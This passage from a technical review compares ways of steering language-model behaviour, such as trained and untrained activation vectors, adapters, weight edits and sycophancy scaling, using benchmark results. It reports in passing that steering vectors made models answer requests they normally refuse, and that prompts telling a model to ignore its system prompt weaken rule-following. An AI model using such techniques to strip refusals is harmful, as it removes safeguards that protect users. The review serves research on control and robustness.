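The LoRA and LoReFT interventions in the table have rank 4, while a vector has rank 1. LoRA and LoReFT do better on the 2B model, but the vector does clearly better on Gemma 3. LoRA and LoReFT also act in four layers, while the vector acts in one, and LoRA edits weights inside the blocks. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether higher rank is a disadvantage in large models.

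The vector's score depends heavily on its layer, falling from 0.892 on the 9B subset for layer 20 to 0.624 on the one for layer 31. The concepts in the two subsets seem about equally difficult, because prompting scores 1.075 on one and 1.072 on the other. LoRA and LoReFT use the same four layers for both subsets, and each method's score also barely changes. Much of the vector's lead over LoRA at layer 20 therefore comes from a good choice of layer.

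LoReFT's collapse on the largest model is probably due more to poor tuning than to the method itself. Wu and colleagues judged that finding good settings for LoReFT on that model would take impractically many runs. They also think a longer search could improve LoRA.

### Comparing vectors at equal coherence

AxBench combines the wanted effect and the quality of the text into one number. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) separate the two. They adjusted each intervention's coefficient until the answers averaged 80 out of 100 for coherence, then measured how strongly the answers showed a trait. They tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), with ten answers to each of 20 questions per trait.

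The training data also make this a better test of activation addition. The steered model wrote both sets of answers itself, following opposite instructions for the same questions. The two researchers kept only coherent answers that followed the instruction.

They trained vectors with two losses. One was the language-modelling loss. The other, which they call MSE, makes the steered model imitate the effect of a prompt:

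1. The model answers a question after an instruction to show the trait.
2. A program records the hidden states for every token of that answer.
3. It runs the same answer through the model without the instruction but with the vector added.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the vector to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of hidden states.

| One vector in one layer | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
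|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained, language-modelling loss | 72.5 | 88.4 | 69.5 |
| Trained, imitating the prompt | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |

Training helps a lot on both Llama models and hurts slightly on Qwen. When Heyman and Vandeputte instead matched the coherence of prompted answers, the trained vectors scored higher on all three models. On Qwen, they scored 51.8 and 48.8, against 34.8 for the difference in means. How much training helps, and on Qwen whether it helps at all, depends on how much incoherence an operator accepts.

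### Steering some tokens more than others

A prompt does not affect every token equally. Heyman and Vandeputte subtracted the hidden states of an unprompted model from those of a prompted one, and found large differences at some tokens and almost none at others. A fixed vector shifts all of them by the same amount. They therefore let the strength depend on the hidden state:

h ← h + α max(0, w·h + b) z

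Here z is the steering direction, which is trained together with w and b. If w·h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, h moves by 3αz at the first token and doesn't change at the second. Because the factor multiplying αz is never negative, the sign of α always determines whether h moves in the direction of z or the opposite direction, unlike with the adapter in the two-state example.

On the trait test, this change raised the single-layer scores of the prompt-imitating vectors to between 83.3 and 98.8. Adding a constant vector in every layer worked better, with scores of 96.1 or higher. Combining the two changes made little further difference on this test.

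On AxBench, all of the following interventions use one direction per layer and imitate the activations of a prompted model:

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B, layer-20 concepts | Gemma 2 9B, layer-20 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant strength, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
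| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Most of the improvement comes from acting in more layers, even though each layer's edit still has only one direction. This is another reason not to attribute the earlier differences between vectors and adapters to rank. Varying the strength adds less here. Wu and colleagues also tried learning the strength for each token while developing RePS, but found only insignificant gains.

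The best version beats prompting on both subsets, though only by a small margin on the 9B model. On the 2B model, it wins because its answers contain more of the concept, though they are noticeably less relevant to the question. Heyman and Vandeputte also list an earlier system, HyperSteer, that narrowly beat prompting on the same subsets, with scores of 0.742 and 1.091. HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate an intervention from the instruction and a description of the concept.

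Instructions about format, such as the number of sections in an answer, were harder. Prompting got 61.8% to 85.7% compliance across four models. The best activation method for each model clearly beat prompting only on Mistral 7B (69.2% to 61.8%). It was about two points ahead on Gemma 2 2B and behind on the other two. A trained vector with a constant coefficient of 1 in one layer reached 10.7% to 19.0%, barely better than no steering on three of the models. An older difference-in-means method that adapts its strength reached 19.8% to 39.1%, so a trained direction can lose to an untrained one when its strength is wrong. Steering a single layer with a trained, varying strength reached 54.9% to 66.1%.

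On Gemma 2 9B, combining a prompt with the single-layer, varying-strength steering method raised compliance from 85.7% with the prompt alone to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence.

### Keeping the direction and training only the strength

It is possible to train the strength without training the direction. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, first find a direction d in each layer with a classifier or a difference in means. They then learn a second vector c from just ten example answers, with the ordinary language-modelling loss:

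h ← h + (c·[h, 1]) d

The notation [h, 1] means the hidden state with a 1 appended, so c can include a constant. The method calculates the whole coefficient from the text, so the operator has no α to set.

Hsu and colleagues tested it on tasks as different as positive sentiment, step-by-step arithmetic and translation, with 50 test prompts for each. The model had to perform the task without any instruction to do so. The average accuracy on ten tasks was:

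| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction, fixed coefficient | 64.0 | 75.1 | 74.6 | 52.5 |
| Fixed direction, learned strength | 86.3 | 88.4 | 83.5 | 58.3 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 78.8 | 77.9 | 82.9 | 62.4 |
| ReFT, rank 1 | 76.8 | 84.9 | 73.7 | 65.1 |

The trained adapters beat fixed-coefficient steering in seven of the eight comparisons, but learning only the steering strength worked better than the adapters on the three larger models. Raising the rank of LoRA and ReFT did not consistently improve them, which is more direct evidence about rank than the RePS table provides.

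The average excludes an eleventh task, which is to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. LoRA and ReFT succeeded on at most 2% of these requests, while the untrained vectors succeeded on 39% to 76%. If this task were included, LoRA would average 71.0 on the 70B model, behind fixed-coefficient steering at 74.4.

The adapters learned from only ten answers, whereas the activation methods also had 50 to 200 labelled prompts for finding the direction. Hsu and colleagues argue that such labels are much easier to obtain than complete answers, but the comparison still favours methods that can use the labels.

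The advantage of a learned strength varied greatly between tasks. It raised accuracy on arithmetic from 42% to 76%, averaged over the four models. It made little difference on positive sentiment, and on elaborate vocabulary the fixed coefficient was about five points better. Activation addition is evidently adequate for some changes of tone and style.

Even a random direction became useful when its strength could vary. On Qwen, random directions with learned strengths averaged 72.4% over all eleven tasks, compared with 65.1% for carefully chosen directions with a fixed coefficient, though the chosen directions scored higher on the other models. High accuracy after training therefore doesn't show that the underlying direction represents the behaviour.

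Trained methods can also have larger off-target effects. When Hsu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 70B towards refusing toxic requests, accuracy on the unrelated sentiment task fell by 95 points with LoRA, 61 with ReFT, 46 with a learned strength and 14 with a fixed coefficient. But when they steered the same model towards step-by-step arithmetic, its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by 46 points with the fixed coefficient and by 4 to 10 with the trained methods.

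### Improving on activation addition without training

Some of the advantage of trained interventions may come from where they act. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a difference-in-means vector v to choose small weight edits, with no gradient descent. For each attention head and each neuron in a feed-forward block, with output weights W, the edit is

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is v scaled to length one, and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length one. The edit therefore writes only along v, and responds most to inputs that already made the component write along v.

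The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for an average input. The method sets λ to zero if the size of g is below a threshold. Otherwise, it subtracts the threshold from the size of g, divides the result by a constant and gives it the sign of g. With a threshold of 0.1 and a constant of 0.5, components with g = 0.5, −0.2 and 0.05 get strengths of 0.8, −0.2 and 0. The edit strengthens components that support the behaviour, weakens those that oppose it and leaves the rest unchanged.

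Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, their method beat the best activation-steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness, and 12.2% when the aim was to shorten the model's reasoning. They also report a better trade-off between behaviour and general usefulness than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. The developers made these comparisons themselves, but the results agree with those of Perin and colleagues, whose untrained weight edit also outperformed activation steering with the same kind of vector.

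### Suppressing a concept

A trained vector can also suppress a concept when its coefficient is negative. Wu and her co-authors tested this with instructions rewritten to invite the concept, and they replaced the concept rating c with 2 − c, so that avoiding the concept earns the full 2 points. Prompting did better than the trained vector on all six tests. It scored 1.297 on the 12B model, against 1.035 for the RePS vector, and 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model. Wu and her co-authors did not include the difference in means, so these results can't show whether training helps suppression.

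RePS did no better than the language-modelling loss on Gemma 2, but it scored 0.12 higher on Gemma 3 12B and 0.09 higher on Gemma 3 27B.

The vectors did better when users tried to override the rule. This test used 20 rules about form, such as a ban on emojis, and the attacking prompts told the model to ignore its system prompt:

| Method | 12B, no attack | 12B, attack | 27B, no attack | 27B, attack |
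|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the question | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the question | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

The vector was ahead even without an attack, unlike on the AxBench concepts. However, the researchers chose its coefficient using the results without an attack, which favours it in those columns. The attack still lowered the vector's score by about a quarter on both models. The vector worked well against emojis and exclamation marks but poorly against the passive voice and the past tense.

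A different attack fills the prompt with up to 200 examples that break the rule. On the 12B model, the vector resisted it about as well as a system prompt placed after the question, and much better than one placed before the question.

### Training the control channel from the start

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, build steering into pretraining. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate encoder that receives a list of features the next stretch of text should or shouldn't contain. The part of the model that generates text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. During pretraining, a program takes the features from the real text, so the list is accurate and the model learns to follow it.

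Mancelle was compared with ordinary models on 100 AxBench concepts at 12 strengths, with the concept rating plotted against the quality of the text. Mancelle steered more strongly than prompting, LoRA and activation addition did on Pythia 2.8B, an open model of similar size and training. Difference-in-means steering came close only at strengths where text quality had already collapsed. Against two models trained much more extensively, Mancelle only matched the steering strength of prompting, and its answers were worse overall.

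Mancelle has a clearer advantage in resisting attacks. In one test, a language model repeatedly rewrote a suffix added to each instruction, trying to make the concept disappear. Prompting kept 26% and 19% of its concept score on the two stronger models, while Mancelle kept 92% when steered with vectors made from example texts. Attacks that directly alter hidden states weakened Mancelle about as much as they weakened ordinary steering.

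A developer can't add this channel to an existing model, so it is not a substitute for a trained vector or adapter. It also changes the architecture, the data and the later fine-tuning. Tests of a smaller model with and without the channel, using the same data and training recipe, support the conclusion that the channel itself improves control.

### How fair are the comparisons?

In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues gave each combination of training objective and intervention 72 tuning runs on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on Gemma 3. This makes the comparison between RePS and language modelling reasonably fair, but the difference-in-means scores came from another paper and were not part of that search. The tuning also used only three concepts, which they chose because the scores of RePS vectors on those concepts tracked the average well. This choice could slightly favour RePS.

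Activation addition may look worse in AxBench than it would with carefully matched texts. AxBench computes the difference in means from two sets of answers to different instructions, written by different models, rather than from true contrast pairs. The vector therefore also contains whatever separates the two writers and the two sets of instructions. RePS used two answers to the same instruction. Unequal data can't explain the whole gap, because ReFT-r1 used AxBench's original data and still scored more than twice as high as the difference in means.

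AxBench also puts trained methods at a disadvantage against prompting. For a mathematical concept, it takes training instructions from mathematics datasets but tests on general instructions. Prompting needs no training examples, so the mismatch doesn't affect it. Wu et al. removed the mismatch for Gemma 3, and prompting still outperformed the trained methods.

An automatic judge may reward features that have little to do with steering. During RePS development, models trained without the token that ends an answer scored higher, and the researchers suspect that the judge simply gives longer answers higher scores. For Gemma 3, they raised the maximum answer length from 128 to 768 tokens, the length at which prompting did best on average, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the other model family.

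Many AxBench concepts are topics or particular words, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the concept descriptions often misses higher-level ideas. A high score for steering towards gambling terms is therefore weak evidence that a method can steer honesty. The tests of traits by Heyman and Vandeputte are closer to behaviours like honesty. So are Clark's moral dilemmas, where *AntiPaSTO* mostly beat activation addition but caused many off-target changes.

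**The best coefficient.** AxBench reports the score at one selected coefficient for each concept. Consider the average scores of two hypothetical interventions:

| α | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Erratic | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

AxBench rates the two interventions as equally good, although only one would respond predictably when someone turns the coefficient up or down. Its total score is also unsuitable for checking whether a higher coefficient makes the concept stronger, because the total should fall once text quality drops, even if the concept keeps getting stronger. AxBench therefore measures the highest score an intervention reaches and doesn't test whether the coefficient reliably controls the concept's strength.

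Choosing a separate coefficient for each concept also gives steering an advantage over prompting, which has no equivalent setting in the benchmark. Choosing the coefficients on five instructions and testing them on five others prevents the most obvious inflation of the scores, but someone who used one coefficient for all concepts would probably get worse results.

### What each method costs

A difference in means requires no training, but someone still has to find its coefficient. AxBench's procedure takes 70 answers for each concept, 14 coefficients times five instructions, and three ratings of each answer. In the experiments of Hsu and colleagues, the search for a fixed coefficient took far longer than learning a variable strength:

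| Model | Search for a fixed coefficient | Training a variable strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 177 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The search is slow because the model has to write a complete answer for every prompt and coefficient. Training can process existing answers in parallel.

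Training a RePS intervention takes about 5 to 8 minutes per concept. The intervention then still needs a coefficient search, for which Wu and colleagues report at most 10 minutes of text generation per concept. Training therefore adds little to the total time once the settings are known. Finding those settings took about 1,000 runs, but later concepts can use the same settings. *AntiPaSTO* takes about an hour per axis.

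The training texts are cheap if a language model writes them. AxBench's examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so 144 of them cost less than one cent. However, model-written examples reflect the habits of the model that wrote them, and examples that need human judgement would cost much more.

Mancelle reverses this pattern. A new concept can require only a one-sentence description, as with prompting, but preparing the features took 5% to 10% of the computing budget, even though the model trained on the same texts almost ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to avoid this repetition would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

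How much computation an intervention adds when the model runs depends on whether it changes weights or activations. A merged LoRA adapter adds none, and neither does an edit from *Steer2Edit*. An activation edit adds only a few operations per token, but it alters the standard sequence of calculations, and Sun and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to use with software optimised for that sequence.

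Merging is less convenient when users want different behaviours or strengths. It fixes the coefficient, so changing it means editing the weights again, and a server can't merge a different adapter for every user at once. Using a separate adapter keeps the coefficient adjustable but brings back some of the extra computation.

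## Does behaviour follow the coefficient in order, and how reliably?

With several methods, some of which use no gradient training, the behaviour gets stronger on average as the coefficient increases, over a limited range. This pattern is much less reliable on individual prompts, and strengthening a second behaviour often disrupts the first. Benchmarks such as AxBench can't show how behaviour changes with the coefficient, because they report results only at the best coefficient for each concept.

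### How to measure order

Suppose an operator tests five prompts at five coefficients, and a judge scores each answer's honesty from 0 to 10. The judge also rates coherence from 0 to 100:

| | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Prompt 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Prompt 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
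| Average honesty | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Average coherence | 84 | 93 | 95 | 91 | 55 |

On average, the behaviour gets stronger with each increase in the coefficient, but only the first two prompts show this pattern individually. As the coefficient increases, the behaviour fluctuates on the third prompt, weakens on the fourth and doesn't change on the fifth.

The simplest measure of order is the share of steps between adjacent coefficients that move behaviour in the right direction. This is 4 out of 4 for the average across prompts, but only 10 out of 20 for the individual prompts.

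Without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of coefficients and d is the difference between a coefficient's rank and its score's rank. Swapping two neighbouring scores out of five gives ρ = 0.9. In the example, the average curve has ρ = 1, while the five prompts have 1, 1, 0.32, −1 and no defined value, because a flat line has no order. Counting the flat line as zero, the mean over prompts is 0.26. A ρ computed on averages therefore answers a different question from an average of ρ over prompts, and papers report both kinds.

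The rank correlation ρ and the share of steps in the correct direction both ignore how much the behaviour changes. A curve that rises from 5.0 to 5.1 in perfect order has the same ρ as one that rises from 0 to 10. The share of correct steps also depends on how many coefficients are tested, because sampling noise can more easily reverse small steps. Testing 50 coefficients instead of five over the same range could halve that share without any change in the intervention.

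If the operator requires a coherence of at least 80, the usable coefficients in the example run from −2 to 1, and honesty can change by 2.2 points instead of 3.2. For a trained intervention, the operator would also have to repeat the whole test with other random seeds.

The average effect of a real vector can also differ from its effect on a single input. Even for the six behaviours that Braun found easiest to steer, steering shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of test inputs.

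### Scaling a hidden state instead of adding to it

Chen and colleagues set out to get ordered control of sycophancy in both directions. Their method, PCA-guided Activation Scaling (PAS), adjusts components that the hidden state already has. It begins with 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU:

1. The model answers each question without hearing any opinion, and a program picks a different option as the user's mistaken view.
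2. The program writes two versions of the question, both ending in "Answer: (A)". In the sycophantic version, option A is the one the user favours. In the honest version, option A is the model's own answer and the user favours another option.
3. The program records a hidden state near the end of each version and subtracts the honest one from the sycophantic one.
4. It subtracts the average difference, μ, from all 200 differences, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the remainders vary most.

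PAS keeps 100 directions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 150 for Gemma 2 9B. These directions describe how individual questions depart from the average difference μ, which activation addition would use as its steering vector. This fits the researchers' view that sycophancy has several dimensions.

While the model runs, PAS splits h − μ into a part z inside the chosen directions and a remainder r. It then scales the two parts differently:

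h′ = μ + β²z + βr

The coefficient is β, and β = 1 leaves the model unchanged. If z has length 2 and r has length 4 at β = 1, their lengths become 0.5 and 2 at β = 0.5, and 4.5 and 6 at β = 1.5. The ratio of z's length to r's is therefore 0.25 at β = 0.5, 0.5 at β = 1, and 0.75 at β = 1.5. This ratio probably matters more than the lengths themselves, because later blocks rescale the hidden state before using it.

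Chen and colleagues show by experiment that a larger β makes a model more honest, but they make no claim about the mechanism. Their layer search suggests a possible explanation. Raising β increases the share of the squared length of h − μ that lies in the selected directions, and in the layer they chose for Qwen, this share was higher for honest prompts (54%) than for sycophantic ones (46%).

Multiplying out the formula reveals a second possible cause:

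h′ = βh − (β − 1)μ + (β² − β)z

The middle term subtracts some of the average sycophantic difference when β is above 1 and adds some when β is below 1. PAS therefore includes a form of activation addition, although the paper describes it as rescaling. This term alone can't explain the results, because the ablations show that changing the exponent on z leaves the term in place but stops behaviour from following the coefficient in order.

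### The results against contrastive activation addition

Chen and colleagues tested six values of β, from 0.5 to 1.8, on three models and three datasets. Two datasets test whether the model gives in to a user's opinion, and the third consists of mathematics problems to which a user suggests a wrong answer. They counted each answer as honest, sycophantic or neither. The table gives the largest change in percentage points from the unsteered model, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

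| Method | Honesty up | Honesty down | Sycophancy down | Sycophancy up | Reported ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | 13.5 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 0.92 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 8.2 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Example answers in the prompt | 11.7 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| Rotation towards a fixed angle | 2.2 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 13.2 | −0.29 |
| Conceptor (a soft projection) | 4.0 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 5.6 | −0.23 |

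PAS moved behaviour only somewhat further than contrastive activation addition, but behaviour followed the order of the coefficients much more consistently. Its Spearman correlation (ρ) averaged 0.92. With six settings, swapping one pair of neighbours in an otherwise perfect ordering gives ρ = 0.94, so this average amounts to slightly more than one such swap per curve.

The negative value for contrastive activation addition is misleading. Its vector points towards sycophancy, so honesty should fall as the coefficient rises, and a vector that worked perfectly would score −1. The full table of results allows a check. Correlating honesty with the raw coefficient gives an average of −0.13, almost the reported figure. With the sign reversed, so that +1 means the intended effect, the nine values are:

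| Model | Claims about language tasks | Feedback | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.45 | −0.49 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | −0.76 | 0.61 |

Contrastive activation addition worked in the intended direction in six of the nine cases, but its average of 0.13 is far below PAS. Even an operator who knew the best sign for each case in advance would average only 0.50.

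These figures also depend on the range of coefficients tested. Gemma's ran from −180 to 180, and at 180 more than half of its answers to the feedback questions were neither honest nor sycophantic. Limiting the range to between −80 and 80 raises ρ on the language-task claims from 0.38 to 0.82, but lowers it on the feedback questions from 0.79 to 0.22. Comparing methods fairly would require setting a usable range for each by the same standard of coherence.

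PAS also worked on open-ended questions, though the directions came from multiple-choice prompts. The average ρ for honesty was 0.94 over six combinations of model and dataset. Each combination had only 30 questions, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence indicative. The weakest case shows that a fairly high ρ can accompany a small, uneven effect. As β rose, Llama's honesty rate on one dataset was 52.6%, 54.5%, 50.0%, 59.1%, 61.9% and 60.0%. The rate fell at two of the five steps and rose only 7.4 points overall, yet ρ is 0.77. Six values in random order would reach at least 0.77 about one time in twenty.

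### How fragile the order is

Small changes to PAS destroy its order:

| Version | ρ |
|---|---|
| Full method (β² and β) | 0.92 |
| β^1.5 and β^0.5 | 0.48 |
| β^1.5 and β | 0.32 |
| β^2.5 and β | 0.14 |
| Different layer | 0.18 |
| Different number of directions | 0.09 |
| Remainder only | 0.18 |
| Chosen directions only | −0.21 |

Chen and colleagues read this as proof that each part is necessary. It also means an operator has little room for error. An automatic search, which takes less than an hour per model on one graphics processor, picks the layer and the number of directions by how well they separate the honest prompts from the sycophantic ones. But the paper gives no comparable procedure for choosing the exponents, so it is unclear whether the same pair would work for another behaviour or a larger model.

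A higher honesty score doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In one example, a user suggests the wrong probability for drawing three consecutive cards of one suit. Llama's answer matches the suggestion up to β = 1 and is correct from β = 1.2. At β = 1.8 the answer is still correct, but only because Llama halves both the number of winning hands and the total number of hands, and the two errors cancel.

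PAS uses no gradient descent, so its results show that the average effect can follow the coefficient without training, at least for sycophancy in models of this size.

### One set of curves for vectors, adapters and weights

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on trained interventions, because they varied the coefficient for several kinds in the same study. They trained vectors, LoRA adapters and direct edits to one weight matrix on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using both the language-modelling loss and RePS. They also included a difference-in-means vector. The tests covered psychopathy, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts.

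Preference and utility, the two measures introduced earlier, use the probabilities P₊ and P₋ of matched answers with and without the behaviour:

preference = log(P₊/P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose the unsteered model gives a glowing restaurant review a probability of 0.03 and a scathing one 0.01. Preference is log 3, or 1.1, and utility is −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.018 and 0.002, preference doubles to 2.2 and utility falls to −3.9. The glowing review is now less likely than before, even though it has gone from three to nine times as likely as the scathing one. A preference curve can therefore rise without the model writing more glowing reviews.

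(Real answers have many tokens and tiny probabilities, so Xu and colleagues sometimes average over tokens. Two averages such as 0.6 and 0.5 can add up to more than one, and the utility formula then has no value.)

The curves had a similar shape for every method, with preference levelling off and utility falling as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction. Stronger steering therefore reduces utility for trained vectors and adapters in much the same way as for a difference in means, though the useful coefficients differ.

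### Why strength stops helping

Xu and colleagues attribute the shared shape to strong steering pushing hidden states out of their normal range, which they call the activation manifold. They express how reliably later layers can decode a state as a number between 0 and 1:

D(α) = [1 + (α − a)²/L]^(−p)

D is highest at α = a and falls on either side. L controls how soon the decline begins, and p how steep it is far away. Positive and negative coefficients have separate values of a, L and p, because models often respond more readily in one direction. The two curves are then

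preference(α) = (kα + c)D(α) + b

utility(α) = uD(α) + b′

where k is the effect per unit of steering and c, b, u and b′ are constants. The direction itself affects preference, while utility changes only through the loss of reliability.

This formula doesn't guarantee order. Let k = 0.5, L = 100 and a = b = c = 0. The preference then depends heavily on p:

| α | Preference, p = 0.5 | Preference, p = 1 |
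|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

With p = 0.5, preference approaches 5 without reversing, whereas with p = 1 it peaks at α = 10 and then falls back towards zero. The same explanation can therefore account for both ordered control and a reversal, and only measurement shows which one an operator has.

The formulas fit the measured curves closely, usually with an R² above 0.95. (R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a prediction no better than the average.) But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, so it can fit many smooth curves whether or not the manifold explanation is right. Xu and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they fitted the curves on the training texts and used them to predict preference on new texts. The results for the AxBench concepts were:

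| Intervention | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| LoRA, language modelling | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.74 | −0.13 |
| Weight edit, language modelling | −4.25 | −12.03 |
| Weight edit, RePS | −1.16 | −3.82 |

On AxBench, the curves for vectors carried over reasonably well to new texts, but those for weight edits did not carry over at all. Most of the curves for power-seeking and psychopathy transferred well. A likely reason for the failure on AxBench is that an edit whose effect depends on the hidden state can behave differently on the texts it was trained on, and each AxBench concept had only 64 training examples. Operators should calibrate an adapter or a weight edit on texts that weren't used to train it.

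Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to design a training loss called SPLIT. It keeps both answers probable, to protect utility, and penalises the model if the gap between them is below a margin θ:

L = λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

Here L₊ and L₋ are the language-modelling losses on the two answers, and λ₊, λ₋ and γ are weights. On AxBench, steering vectors trained with SPLIT had an overall score of 1.65 on Gemma, compared with 1.56 for RePS, but the scores were about the same on Qwen. Like RePS, SPLIT has no loss term that compares coefficients, so it may allow stronger steering before damage appears without making behaviour change more consistently with the coefficient.

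### How well prompts do on the same test

An operator could also request a level of humour in the prompt. *Beyond Steering* (2025), a workshop paper, proposed a way to measure whether a model follows such requests along a graded scale. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the full version of the study. Despite the first paper's title, the experiments test prompting rather than steering.

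The prompts specify a level from 0 to 4. For each of 75 inputs per task, the model writes five texts, and GPT-4.1 judges which text in every pair has more of the quality. It sees each pair in both orders because the researchers found that judges are sensitive to position. The comparisons produce a ranking, and ρ measures how well it agrees with the requested levels. The final score is the average of ρ over inputs, the stricter of the two ways to use ρ.

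When prompted to control a single quality on a five-level worded scale, the two stronger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, usually scored 0.9 or more. Clarity was the main exception. Gemma scored only 0.15 for clarity when turning structured data into text, and Llama 3.2 11B scored −0.02 for clarity when writing arguments. The high scores for most other qualities weaken the case that graded control requires a coefficient, although a prompt still offers no setting between its levels.

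Control deteriorated when the prompt specified a second quality. The second quality either stayed at one level throughout the ranking or changed at random from text to text. These are the results for stories:

| Quality and model | Alone | Second quality fixed | Second quality random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, Llama | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Humour, Gemma | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Humour, Qwen | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
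| Clarity, Llama | 0.45 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Clarity, Gemma | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Clarity, Qwen | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Humour was paired with persuasiveness, and clarity with politeness. Gemma's control over clarity nearly disappeared, even though a text can be clear at any level of politeness. The decline affected most inputs and wasn't due to a few extreme cases. The size of the effect varied so much between models that a result from one is weak evidence about another.

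### Turning several dials at once

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*, tried to solve this problem by steering activations. They trained a classifier to distinguish hidden states for the high end of a personality trait from those for the low end, and used its weights, scaled to length one, as a steering vector. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 read the model's short answers to a personality questionnaire and scored each trait from 1 to 5.

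When traits were steered one at a time, scores for the three traits shown rose in order with the coefficient. But the researchers excluded every setting that raised perplexity by more than 50%, so this result covers only the settings that remained. They propose the same limit for users, along with a maximum 25% drop in a measure of text quality. The lower end of the range is the weakest setting with a statistically significant effect.

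Hoppe and colleagues found that vectors that worked separately interfered with each other when combined. The first vector shifts the hidden states that reach later layers, so the next vector acts on states unlike those its classifier was trained on. Their solution, Sequential Adaptive Steering, trains the classifiers one after another, each new one on a mixture of ordinary states and states shifted by the earlier vectors at random strengths.

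They then tried to raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness:

| Setting | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Vectors trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| In sequence, random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

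Training the vectors in sequence produced much larger shifts than training them separately, at about half the perplexity. It still raised perplexity by 46% over the unsteered model, close to the 50% limit. At a coefficient of 1.5, perplexity reached 18.65 with the sequentially trained vectors and exceeded 83 with the separately trained ones. Making the separately trained vectors perpendicular after training didn't help, so the overlap between their directions can't be the only problem.

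Merging adapters worked less well. When Hoppe and colleagues averaged the weights of three LoRA adapters, extraversion and agreeableness barely changed, while conscientiousness, which they had not meant to change, fell by 1.11 points. Averaging three adapters cuts each to a third of its strength, which may explain the small effects. *Persona Cartography* reports roughly additive effects from adding adapters together.

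The safe strength for each slider falls as more traits become active. The vectors also depend on the order of training, so adding a trait means retraining the vectors that come after it. The experiment reports only a few chosen profiles, so it doesn't show that behaviour still follows each slider in order while the others move. The random second level in the test by Labroo and colleagues would check this directly.

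*Beyond Linear Steering*, by Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, replaces separate vectors with a single nonlinear classifier for all the attributes. The method computes the steering direction from the classifier's gradient while the model runs, so the direction can change with the hidden state. It therefore doesn't assume that separate effects add up.

### Directions, seeds and models

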